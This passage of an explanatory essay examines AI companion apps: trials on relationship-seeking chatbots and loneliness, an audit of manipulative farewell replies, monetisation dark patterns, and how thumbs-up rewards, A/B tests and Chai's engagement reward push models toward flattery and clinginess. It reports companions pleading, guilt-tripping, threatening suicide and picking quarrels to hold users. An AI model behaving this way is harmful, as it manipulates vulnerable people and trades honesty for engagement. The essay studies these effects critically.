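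**App blockers** are among the few products that people buy purely to restrict themselves. Laibson's main examples are the blocker Freedom and an alarm clock that jumps off the nightstand. He leaves out stickK, a website for commitment contracts, because behavioural economists created it. Revenue understates the demand for self-restraint, since people can also restrain themselves for free. Laibson, for example, says he saved thousands of hours by deleting a chess app.

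**Weight-loss drugs** such as semaglutide have been by far the most successful of the newer products. They grew out of diabetes treatments, and in the main trial of semaglutide for obesity, people lost about 15% of their weight on average in 68 weeks. The drugs reduce appetite, so users have less temptation to resist. Most are weekly injections, so a person decides once a week, when they may not be hungry, and can't reverse the decision at dinner. People tend to regain much of the weight when they stop, which gives manufacturers long-term customers whose interests match their own fairly well.

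### The commitment puzzle

People accept many restraints that they rarely shop for. Laibson points out that colleges set deadlines, take attendance and ban laptops, while employers require progress reports and fixed hours. Yet no college advertises that it blocks Wi-Fi in class. Laibson calls this the commitment puzzle, because if people understood their self-control problems, institutions should advertise such rules, and if they didn't, companies should find it more profitable to exploit them than to help them.

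He answers that people often choose an institution by how satisfied its members are, without predicting how its rules will affect them. In his model, effort e lowers a worker's well-being by e²/2 today and produces output worth e tomorrow. The best level of effort is 1, which leaves the worker 0.5 better off. Without supervision, a worker with a β of 0.5 chooses an effort of only 0.5 and ends up 0.375 better off. Suppose two employers both pay workers the full value of what they produce, but only one enforces full effort. Its staff will be more satisfied, so applicants who ask around will choose it, even if they think they need no supervision. The employer keeps quiet about the supervision because naive applicants would see it as a drawback.

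This explanation offers some hope for AI companions. Naive users who would never buy a time limit might still choose a restrained companion if its long-term users were visibly happier. The company could advertise those users' satisfaction and say little about the limit.

But the mechanism works only if people have good information about others' experiences and can't easily leave when the restraint starts to limit them. Companion users can switch chatbots much more easily than workers can change employers whenever they feel lazy. Laibson also expects the mechanism to fail when harm takes years to appear, when a product is so new that few people have long experience of it, and when reviews are biased. It works badly at home, where usually nobody enforces the rules. He thinks these failures help explain why governments tax cigarettes and sugary drinks and require seat belts.

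### When restraint sells

Restraint has sold best when people can see the harm, choose before they are tempted, and get most of the pleasure from a substitute.

**Visible harm** gives people a reason to buy a product that reduces it and a way to check whether the product works. A driver who drinks alcohol-free beer knows he will pass a breath test that night, and someone taking semaglutide can step on a scale. Buyers of light cigarettes had no such check. Companion users can notice lost sleep, but they may not notice that they are seeing less of their friends, or may not blame the companion.

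**Choosing ahead of use** lets people decide while they are planning, before they are tempted. The weekly injection works this way, as did the Chennai drivers' payments. But an early choice doesn't help if people can easily undo it, which is why deposit limits do less for gamblers than a national exclusion register. Many people also need someone to offer them the choice, as researchers did with phone limits.

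**A good substitute** reduces what people have to give up. The savings contract offered Philippine smokers nothing in place of cigarettes, and few signed it. Vapes may outsell nicotine gum because they replace more of the experience of smoking, though flavours, marketing and customers who never smoked also contribute to their sales.

A companion that is warm for half an hour and then ends the conversation could meet the last two conditions for users who set the limit themselves and mostly wanted the first half hour. Whether they would see the benefit depends on how they feel about the companion and their own lives after the early weeks.

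## Do people still like an AI companion after weeks of use?

After a month, people enjoy a warm, sociable chatbot slightly less than at first, but they are sadder to part with it. The best evidence comes from a trial by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute that randomly varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend to its users, then followed them for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

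### Five versions of one chatbot

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, a model Meta released in 2024 for anyone to run and modify. The researchers used a steering vector to make it more or less relationship-seeking. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers while computing a reply, and a steering vector is another such list that researchers add to them to shift the reply in a chosen direction. Adding more of the vector strengthens the shift, and subtracting it reverses the shift.

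The trial used five settings, from −1 to +1. At +1, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and past experiences, shared confidences and acted as if it cared about the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as Meta had trained it to. The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly, since users can talk a model out of its instructions. In tests, the steered model kept its manner even when simulated users asked it to change.

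The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race, and assigned each to one version. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday and earned £12 an hour. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or British government policy, and half of them had an AI that remembered earlier conversations. A second group of 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

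### Less pleasure, more attachment

The main comparison is between people who had one of the two relationship-seeking versions and those who had one of the two relationship-avoiding versions. The table shows the average difference in points on 0–100 scales, except in the last row.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | The gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
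| How helpful it was | No clear difference | The gap stayed about the same |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Sadness rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 points higher | The feeling faded in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |
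| Emotional and social health | No clear difference | Compared at the end, allowing for scores at the start |

The relationship-seeking versions' ratings for engagingness fell only slightly, by about 0.17 points a session, or roughly 3 points over the month. The relationship-avoiding versions' ratings rose by slightly more, so at least half of the narrowing of the gap came from people finding those versions more engaging over time.

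People also found conversations about emotional topics more engaging than policy debates at first, but the advantage wore off, and they rated the chatbot as less helpful. Even so, by the fourth week, people who discussed their emotional lives scored 10 points higher on reliance, which covers wanting to talk to the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice.

Fading excitement isn't a bad sign in itself. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships, but that people in them usually feel better understood as they grow closer. Participants in the trial felt less understood by the AI each week, while becoming sadder to stop using it.

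The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end, they told participants that the chatbot's servers would shut down and let them say goodbye, which took extra time and earned no extra money. In the month-long group, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had used the chatbot once. But people with relationship-seeking versions were not clearly more likely to say goodbye, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The test supports the idea that people get attached with repeated use, but gives much weaker support to the idea that relationship-seeking makes them more attached.

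Participants could easily tell whether their chatbot remembered them, but memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable they found it. A month of shared history may therefore be less of a barrier to switching chatbots than it seems, though some users of companion apps have built up much more history than a month of short sessions.

People felt more positive straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, although this effect also shrank over the month. But questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being showed no benefit, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but small average effects.

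People who spent the month discussing their emotional lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed their emotional lives were no worse off, and those who discussed policy were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

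### How many people want it more and like it less?

Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend to each participant's ratings to see whether liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. They measured wanting by sadness at the end of each week. In 23.0% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency. Both rose in 45.2% and both fell in 18.1%. The remaining 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more.

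The 23% figure covers everyone who used the chatbot for a month, including people who debated policy with the coldest version, and it counts any rise or fall, however slight. The effect of relationship-seeking is the difference between the groups. The odds that the researchers report imply that about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking version showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with a relationship-avoiding one. That is one more person for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

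The difference was larger when the conversations more closely resembled those people have with companions. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed their emotional lives with a relationship-seeking version, compared with those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding version.

Sadness at parting is also a rough measure of wanting, because someone can be sad that a thing is ending without feeling any urge to overuse it. The sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Over 90% of them said they had enjoyed the study, so some may have been sorry to lose a pleasant, paid routine.

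The trial couldn't directly measure whether people used the chatbot more than they intended, because the researchers set the schedule. Participants also didn't choose between rival chatbots, and they were paid to take part instead of paying for access. The researchers did ask people what they would pay for a month's access, but only in a preliminary study of 297 people who had tried the chatbot briefly. The main trial's closest measure of demand was a question about seeking AI companionship in future, and people don't always act on their stated intentions.

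### Warm, but not too warm

The trial's results don't fit neatly with either of the predictions about where the market will go.

People liked the most relationship-seeking version less than the moderate one (set at 0.5), so consumer demand should discourage companies from making their companions as clingy as possible. But the moderate version also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future AI companionship. A company that chose the version people liked best would therefore sell the one they found hardest to give up, even if it didn't intend to.

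Many companies may already be close to that point. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found they had become more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at a setting of about 0.3. Customer demand may not have caused the trend, because developers could have made their models friendlier for other reasons. The comparison also relies on another AI model to score the replies.

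The relationship-seeking versions still led by 4 points after 20 sessions. If users are going to tire of a clingy companion and leave for a calmer one, as some people expect, this lead would have to disappear. At the rate it was shrinking, it would have gone after about 11 more sessions, but such trends often level off. In this trial at least, the same versions led in both early and later ratings, but their early lead was almost three times as large. Companies that train models on first impressions may therefore overestimate how strongly users will prefer such versions after weeks of use.

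The later ratings are fairly trustworthy because about nine in ten participants stayed to the end, and dropout rates were similar across versions. But each person tried only one version. Someone who could switch between a warm chatbot and a cool one after a month might have noticed a difference, in favor of either one, that separate ratings miss.

Some of the warm versions' appeal may also have come from flattery. The steered model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% when the researchers raised the setting from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than they used in the trial. A companion that was equally warm but more willing to disagree might have had a different effect.

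The results are more encouraging for assistants, which people choose mostly for practical help, than for companion apps. The cooler versions were just as helpful, so a company that made its assistant more reserved might lose some appeal at first and regain much of it within a month. Companion apps, however, sell the relationship itself. The relationship-seeking versions moved people 14 points toward "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and people are probably slower to replace a chatbot they see as a friend.

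### Comfort tonight, loneliness next month

Experiments that De Freitas reviews found that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness for a while. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Replika made the students less lonely.

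Most trials that ran for weeks have found no lasting relief from loneliness. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which psychologists at the University of British Columbia and their colleagues divided nearly 300 first-term students into three groups. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted daily with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, which may be partly because a fellow student can become a friend to have lunch with.

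*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with Replika to three weeks of word games. Replika had no clear overall effect on people's social lives.

These results fit the experiments that De Freitas reviews, where the relief didn't build up from one day to the next. Users can easily notice the relief and will pay for it, but the lack of progress over months is much harder to see, so a user who feels better after every session has good reason to give the app five stars.

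Heavy use may be harmful, though the evidence for this is weaker. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, which made little consistent difference. Those who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

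Researchers have tried in several studies to work out whether loneliness comes before chatbot use or after it. In one, reported by PsyPost, lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and those who did were lonelier later. However, more chatbot use did not predict a later decline in how connected people felt to others. The researchers called their analysis exploratory and urged caution.

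*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Nature Human Behaviour, August 2026), from Diyi Yang's laboratory at Stanford, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. People who used it that way had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves.

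Stanford University (2026) reports that people who used the chatbots heavily but felt proud of it, or found it meaningful, had good well-being. The same product may help some people and harm others, or people who are happy with their lives may also tend to be happy with how they spend their time.

A one-time survey can't separate these possibilities, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed Character.AI users for about a year, surveying 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them again later. People who were more involved with the app at the start tended to stay more involved. Those who were more involved at the end had lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, and this difference accounted for most of the link between involvement and lower well-being.

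However, a large difference in early involvement went with a barely noticeable difference in later well-being. The researchers also measured involvement, time with other people and well-being in the same final survey, so people who became unhappy during the year might have withdrawn from their friends and turned to the app, instead of the other way round. More than 60% of the original participants didn't answer the second survey, and they may have had quite different experiences.

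In the follow-up, about a quarter of those who replied had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used it more intensively at the start were much more likely to continue, but people who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than others. Among the 331 who stayed, the number who described their relationship with chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Seeking companionship doesn't seem to be enough on its own to keep people using a chatbot, but those who continue often come to see it as a companion.

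The strongest evidence that chatbots displace human company comes from the experiment in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks and became less lonely. Based on what participants wrote afterwards, Zhao and colleagues explain that people without AI asked others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. This may not apply to someone who gives up an AI companion and has nobody else to ask.

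### Is it an addiction?

Some users say they are addicted. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) summarizes a study, led by Karen Shen, of 334 Reddit posts by people describing addictive chatbot use. They reported anxiety when they tried to stop, constant thoughts about the chatbot, and trouble with work, studies and relationships. One described chest pain when not chatting, according to The Brighter Side of News' *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more*. These accounts show that some people struggle badly, but not how common this is, because the researchers looked only at posts from people who already saw their use as a problem.

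Others point to how people react when a companion changes. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal. The comparison is suggestive, but people also grieve for a friend or a pet, so these reactions don't necessarily indicate withdrawal.

A 2026 review in the journal Addictive Behaviors Reports takes a stricter view. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none of this research demonstrates either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan explains the definitions they used. Attachment in the psychological sense requires four things:

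- wanting to stay close to someone,
- turning to them in distress,
- drawing on their support to explore the world, and
- being upset when separated from them.

Problematic use means losing control of the habit, putting it ahead of other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not meet that definition.

The review helps guard against loose language, but it shows only that the evidence is missing. It covers just twelve studies, some of them about robots. Its authors lost the records of their original search and say that their list is not exhaustive. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, presents De Freitas's contrasting view that attachment theory explains these bonds well.

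The Oxford trial doesn't settle the dispute. Its participants showed signs of at least two of the four parts of attachment, since they were sad to part from the chatbot and some wanted to discuss their problems with it between sessions. The trial didn't measure whether the chatbot gave them the confidence to explore the world. It also had almost no chance of detecting addiction, because people can't lose control of their use when someone else schedules it in ten-minute sessions. The "dependency" pattern in 23% of participants is therefore only a possible early sign of addiction.

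Companies can profit from harmful habits that fall short of clinical addiction, such as one that makes each user lose an hour's sleep but never leads any of them to see a doctor. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use among the participants in their experiment, most of whom were not addicts in any clinical sense.

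## What do companion apps do to keep users, and does it pay?

When a user says goodnight, companions on several popular apps often try to keep them talking. People do stay longer, but some of the lines that keep them there also make people say they would quit the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarizes a set of studies that looked at both effects. These studies come closest to directly testing whether customers reject apps that do this, because they compare a tactic's immediate benefit to the seller with the business it might lose later.

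### What companions say when people leave

De Freitas and his co-authors had an AI model pose as a user on six companion apps. In each conversation, the model exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two people sorted the 1,200 replies to the goodbyes.

The companions' replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which is built for mental health and wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies.

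In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before closing the app, and they were more likely to do so after a long conversation. A tactic that responds to goodbyes is therefore more likely to reach people who have already stayed a while.

To see whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion responded either neutrally or with one of five types of reply from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

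In a separate experiment with a fictional app, 1,137 people read a goodbye that ended with one of the same lines. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, and how liable they would hold the company. The ratings in the table are on 0–100 scales.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit | Bad word of mouth | Liability |
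|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 | 61 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 | 66 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 | 76 |

The experiments measured time and messages directly. The last three columns show only what people said about an app they had never used, and nobody in these experiments had a subscription to cancel. People who say they would quit might stay, or they might put up with one needy message but not with one every night.

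The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious. The other lines tended to make people angry, so they wrote back to object, but the anger didn't make them stay longer. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, as they might to a person. A company that saw only the extra messages could mistake them for interest.

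### Does holding people pay?

The results suggest that customers might punish an app for pleading or grabbing, but not for making them curious. The "one more thing" line kept people in the chat about six times as long as a neutral goodbye did, and it had no clear effect on any of the three ratings. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. It may lose its effect with repetition. De Freitas reports that people become less curious when they sense an intent to manipulate, and someone who hears "one more thing" every night would probably start to sense it.

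If companies had tuned these replies for profit, we would expect the hook to be the most common tactic. It appeared in only 58 of the 1,000 replies from the five clingy apps, while pleading appeared in 79 and grabbing in 50. De Freitas and his co-authors leave open whether the replies come from deliberate instructions, training or a side effect of the models. Many characters on apps like PolyBuzz and Character.AI are melodramatic by design, and some users want a possessive lover. The clingy replies are therefore weak evidence that companies planned them, though competition hasn't removed them.

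Even a small rise in cancellations can outweigh a lot of extra use. Suppose an app charges $10 a month and 10% of its subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and pays $100. If pleading raises cancellations to 12%, the average subscriber pays only $83, and the app has to earn 20% more per subscriber each month to compensate. But if pleading persuades one in ten people who were about to cancel to stay, cancellations fall to 9% and the average subscriber pays $111. A company could find out which happens by running an A/B test for several months.

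The results may differ for people who are already attached to their companion. The participants had known theirs for only 15 minutes, and guilt had no detectable role in keeping them in the conversation. In his paper on attachment, De Freitas argues that a companion that acts hurt also makes users want to take care of it. Leaving then means losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. He predicts that such appeals will have a stronger effect on users who are more attached. If he is right, the experiments understate how well pleading works on long-term users.

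### Charging for the relationship

Companions also help to sell subscriptions and extras. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) signed up to Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky as new users in November 2025, explored the free features, bought subscriptions and went through the steps to cancel them. They noted 276 dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. The count involves some judgement, since the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether something was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing.

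All five apps sell virtual currencies, which make it harder for users to see how much real money they have spent. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users some currency for opening the app each day, and Linky gives it out on the page that advertises subscriptions.

The same three apps give the relationship a level, like a character's level in a video game, and higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy. Replika's companion stands in the background of the subscription screen and acts pleased when the user buys it things. Paradot tells users that their companion is forming memories of them, then prompts them to upgrade when they try to view them.

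HiWaifu and Linky show sexualized content on the first screen, even to users who haven't asked for it. Linky also sends dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off means changing at least four settings on two screens. Some users want erotic content, and one person in another study chose an app because it allowed more explicit pictures. The default settings are weaker evidence of demand, because people who came for a friend see the same material.

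Rauh and colleagues also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion asked them not to go and said it would miss them "deeply". Replika's and Linky's asked why. HiWaifu's was slightly reproachful but walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of its blank face. The test used one message per app, so it doesn't show how often each companion behaves this way.

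Apps can use these tactics and still be popular, since the researchers chose the five apps for their large user bases. That doesn't show that the tactics made the apps popular or profitable. Developers may have copied features from mobile games without checking whether they suit a companion.

Customers complain publicly about some of these practices. In Google Play reviews that Rauh and colleagues collected, people objected to subscriptions that cost too much, unlocked too little or were hard to cancel. Such reviews help buyers avoid a bad deal, but they are less useful for predicting whether a buyer will be staying up late with the app three months later.

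### Sixteen romances

People who love their AI companion may put up with behaviour that would make someone with no attachment to it quit. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who were between 18 and 25 when they began a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat history. Some used companion apps and others assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

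Several described companions that ended almost every message with a question, so the conversation never reached a natural stopping point. Four women had worse experiences:

- One companion threatened suicide when the user tried to leave.
- One asked again and again whether the user really loved him, and accused her of being unfaithful.
- One sent jealous notifications while the user was visiting her human boyfriend.
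- One picked quarrels and blocked the user, who then ran through her free messages trying to win him back and had to pay for more.

The woman whose companion threatened suicide ended the relationship and is afraid to try another. The other three were still in their relationships when Chen and Hiniker interviewed them, although the one with the jealous companion was trying to break away. In the farewell experiment, people said that much milder behaviour would make them quit. Four cases can't show how often people stay, particularly as the researchers recruited partly in online communities for companion users. But the cases are a reason to doubt that people's stated intentions predict what attached users will do.

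The quarrels show most clearly how a company can earn money from distress, because the app charges for messages and an argument uses them up. The interviews don't show that anyone designed it to work that way. A company may not have written the suicide threat either, since another user had created that character and based him on a possessive man in a novel.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper on the same 16 people, reports that seven had broken up with their companion and five of those had gone back. Loneliness was a common reason. One woman couldn't stay away for more than a few days and said it felt "like taking drugs". Another user returned after about a year. An app that drives someone away may therefore get them back without changing anything.

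Clinginess also wasn't the main reason people left. Some lost patience when the companion forgot what they had told it, or lost access to it after a technical failure. Others finished their exams, got over a breakup, or found that a companion couldn't share their life as a person could. Competition may therefore put more pressure on companies to improve a companion's memory than to make it less clingy.

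Most participants thought the relationship had been good for them overall. One autistic man talks to his companions for about 20 minutes when he has a meltdown, returns to his family calmer, and thinks the $40 he spends is worth it. He also hides his use from friends who disapprove of AI, hates lying to them, and says he "cannot stop". The company cannot tell from his payments whether the benefits outweigh these problems for him.

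### Who pays

A small minority of users pay. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, reported an average of 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 and about 1.8 million paying users, or 6%, up from 3% in 2024. These figures cover all of the company's consumer products, including a video generator, so the share for its companion apps may be quite different. ChatGPT had a similar share in February 2026, with 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026).

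The few who pay are not necessarily heavy users. Under a flat subscription, someone who chats for 20 minutes a day pays as much as someone who chats for five hours. Spending can become as concentrated as in gambling only where people can keep buying more. MiniMax sells both subscriptions and extra purchases within its apps, and a breakdown of revenue between the two would show how much could come from a few heavy spenders.

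Estimates of the whole market come from firms that track app stores, so their revenue figures probably miss subscriptions bought on websites. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. The news report they cite projected revenue of $120 million for 2025. If that is roughly right, the average app earned about $360,000, while ChatGPT earned more than a hundred times as much as all of them together. Most companionship also seems to happen on general assistants like ChatGPT, so the companies with the most influence over how companions behave earn little of their money from companionship.

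The rapid growth in the number of apps also shows that this market is easy to enter. A company could try offering a gentler companion without building its own model. Getting noticed would be harder, because there are more than 300 rival apps, some of which show new users erotic pictures.

Churn, the share of customers who leave in a given period, affects how much a company loses by annoying its users. Among the devoted Character.AI users who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, only about a quarter had stopped using the app, though people who had left were probably less likely to answer. Companion apps in general have a reputation for sessions as long as those of video games and for losing most of their users in the end.

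If churn is as high as the apps' reputation suggests, clingy tactics cost the apps little revenue. In the earlier example, raising monthly cancellations from 10% to 12% cost the app 17% of its revenue from each subscriber. If 40% cancel every month anyway, raising that to 42% costs only 5%. A company whose customers will soon leave therefore has much less reason to protect their goodwill than one that hopes to keep them for years.

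### Companions that let people go

Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave without pressing them to stay. The farewell studies measured how Flourish replied, not how well it sold, so they don't show whether this wins customers. This kind of product may help its users. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion ended up with better well-being than students without one, and felt more connected to their university. But people who choose a wellness app may want something different from people looking for a lover, so success with students wouldn't show that Replika's customers would accept the same design.

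Users react badly when a companion tries to limit their involvement in the middle of a relationship. Some companions try to discourage overuse by reminding users that they are talking to an AI. One man told Chen and Hiniker that it "feels really bad" to remember this halfway through a conversation. Another user's companion kept telling her to love someone in the real world. She found this painful, argued with it for several days and eventually got it to agree to a relationship.

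Most participants blamed the company or its regulators for such restrictions, not the companion. This gives companies a reason to avoid restraint, because users blame them for cold replies but credit the companion for warm ones.

Character.AI imposed a much stronger limit in November 2025, when it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats. It acted after parents sued and regulators began asking questions, so the change is weak evidence of what customers want.

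Some users would welcome help limiting their use if they could choose it. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that she had to put her phone in a drawer to revise for her exams without texting her companion, and that she would have liked help managing her use. An app lock that she set before revising would have done the same job, and it would have spared her the rejection that other users felt when a companion turned cold without warning.

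*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests designing companion relationships to end. Friends move away and couples separate, but a companion can stay as long as the company keeps its servers running, and users report feeling guilty about abandoning one. Programming companions to die would distress people, just as children in the 1990s were distressed when their Tamagotchis, small digital pets, died of neglect. But some well-cared-for Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left home. A companion could part happily from its user, too, once they had finished their exams or recovered from a breakup.

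Knox and colleagues suggest that designers explore this idea, but they haven't tested it. The seller would lose a customer each time the idea worked, so it would need to charge enough beforehand or rely on recommendations from grateful former users.

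## How do users' choices get into a model's training?

Users' reactions shape the model, so a companion can become clingy or flattering even if no one at the company asked for it. Companies train a scoring system on people's ratings of replies, add thumbs-up clicks to the score, and use A/B tests to decide which version to release.

### From a click to a score

Developers first train a chatbot model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers. After that they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Paying people to score every reply would be too expensive, so developers show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their answers. The reward model can then score as many replies as the training needs.

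Either paid raters or ordinary users can compare the replies. Paid raters can follow instructions to check facts or mark down flattery. Users are unpaid and far more numerous, but they pick whichever reply they like at that moment. ChatGPT has shown its users such comparisons millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposts in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

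The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply give a company another score, which it can add to the first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines many signals, including whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

Take an invented example with two replies to someone who has shared a weak business plan. The candid reply scores 0.8 on quality, and 60% of users would give it a thumbs-up. The flattering reply scores 0.7 on quality, but 75% would approve. If w is the weight on thumbs-ups, the reward is:

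(1−w) × quality + w × thumbs-up

| Weight on thumbs-ups (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The flattering reply scores higher once w passes 0.4, which is the quality gap divided by the sum of the two gaps, or 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.15). Near this threshold, a small change in w can cause a large change in behaviour, because training keeps pushing the model towards whichever reply scores higher, even if the lead is tiny. Two changes that each add 0.25 to w would both look safe when tested separately, but together they would make the model flatter users.

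The tipping point also depends on the subject. If a flattering but wrong answer to a maths question scores 0.5 lower on quality than a correct one and only 0.1 higher on thumbs-ups, training favours the flattering answer only when w is above 0.83. A model trained with w at 0.5 could therefore give honest answers about maths and flattering ones about business plans, and a company that mostly tests maths would not notice the flattery.

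### Why A/B tests select for retention

Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-ups, choices between replies and use of the product. This test can favour clingy models even if the company never trains on retention.

Any update changes a model's manner in ways its developers did not plan. One candidate might be slightly warmer, and another might end more replies with a question. If the company releases whichever version brings more people back, it keeps the unplanned changes that raise retention and discards the rest. Developers build the next candidates from the winner, so the changes add up. Farmers bred tamer animals in a similar way before anyone understood genetics.

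Suppose a company tests two candidate versions of its model every month. Their helpfulness and clinginess vary at random, each with a standard deviation of one point, and a point of either raises retention by the same amount. If the company always keeps the version with higher retention, after a year its model will on average be about 4.8 points more helpful and 4.8 points clingier. If the company could measure helpfulness directly and chose on that alone, the model would on average become about 6.8 points more helpful and no clingier.

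Real A/B tests are noisier than this, and each one measures only the combined effect of several changes. Selection by A/B test is therefore much slower than reinforcement learning, which scores individual replies. It is also harder to notice, because retention doesn't appear in the training code.

Ratings, clicks and short A/B tests all mostly record early reactions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, first-session ratings overstated the later appeal of relationship-seeking by a factor of about 2.6. If flattery's lead in thumbs-ups in the business-plan example shrank by the same factor, it would fall from 0.15 to about 0.06, and flattery would win only when w was above 0.63. The trial varied warmth, which is broader than flattery, so this is only an illustration. The warmer versions also kept a small lead, so a company using later ratings would probably still make its model somewhat warm.

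### Chai's engagement reward

The companion app Chai published an unusually open account of training for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on users' behaviour instead of their opinions. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it. The chatbot wrote four possible answers to each message, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest.

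The best versions of this system made conversations up to 70% longer. Chai also compared three kinds of reward model in a 30-day test on new users. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
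| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

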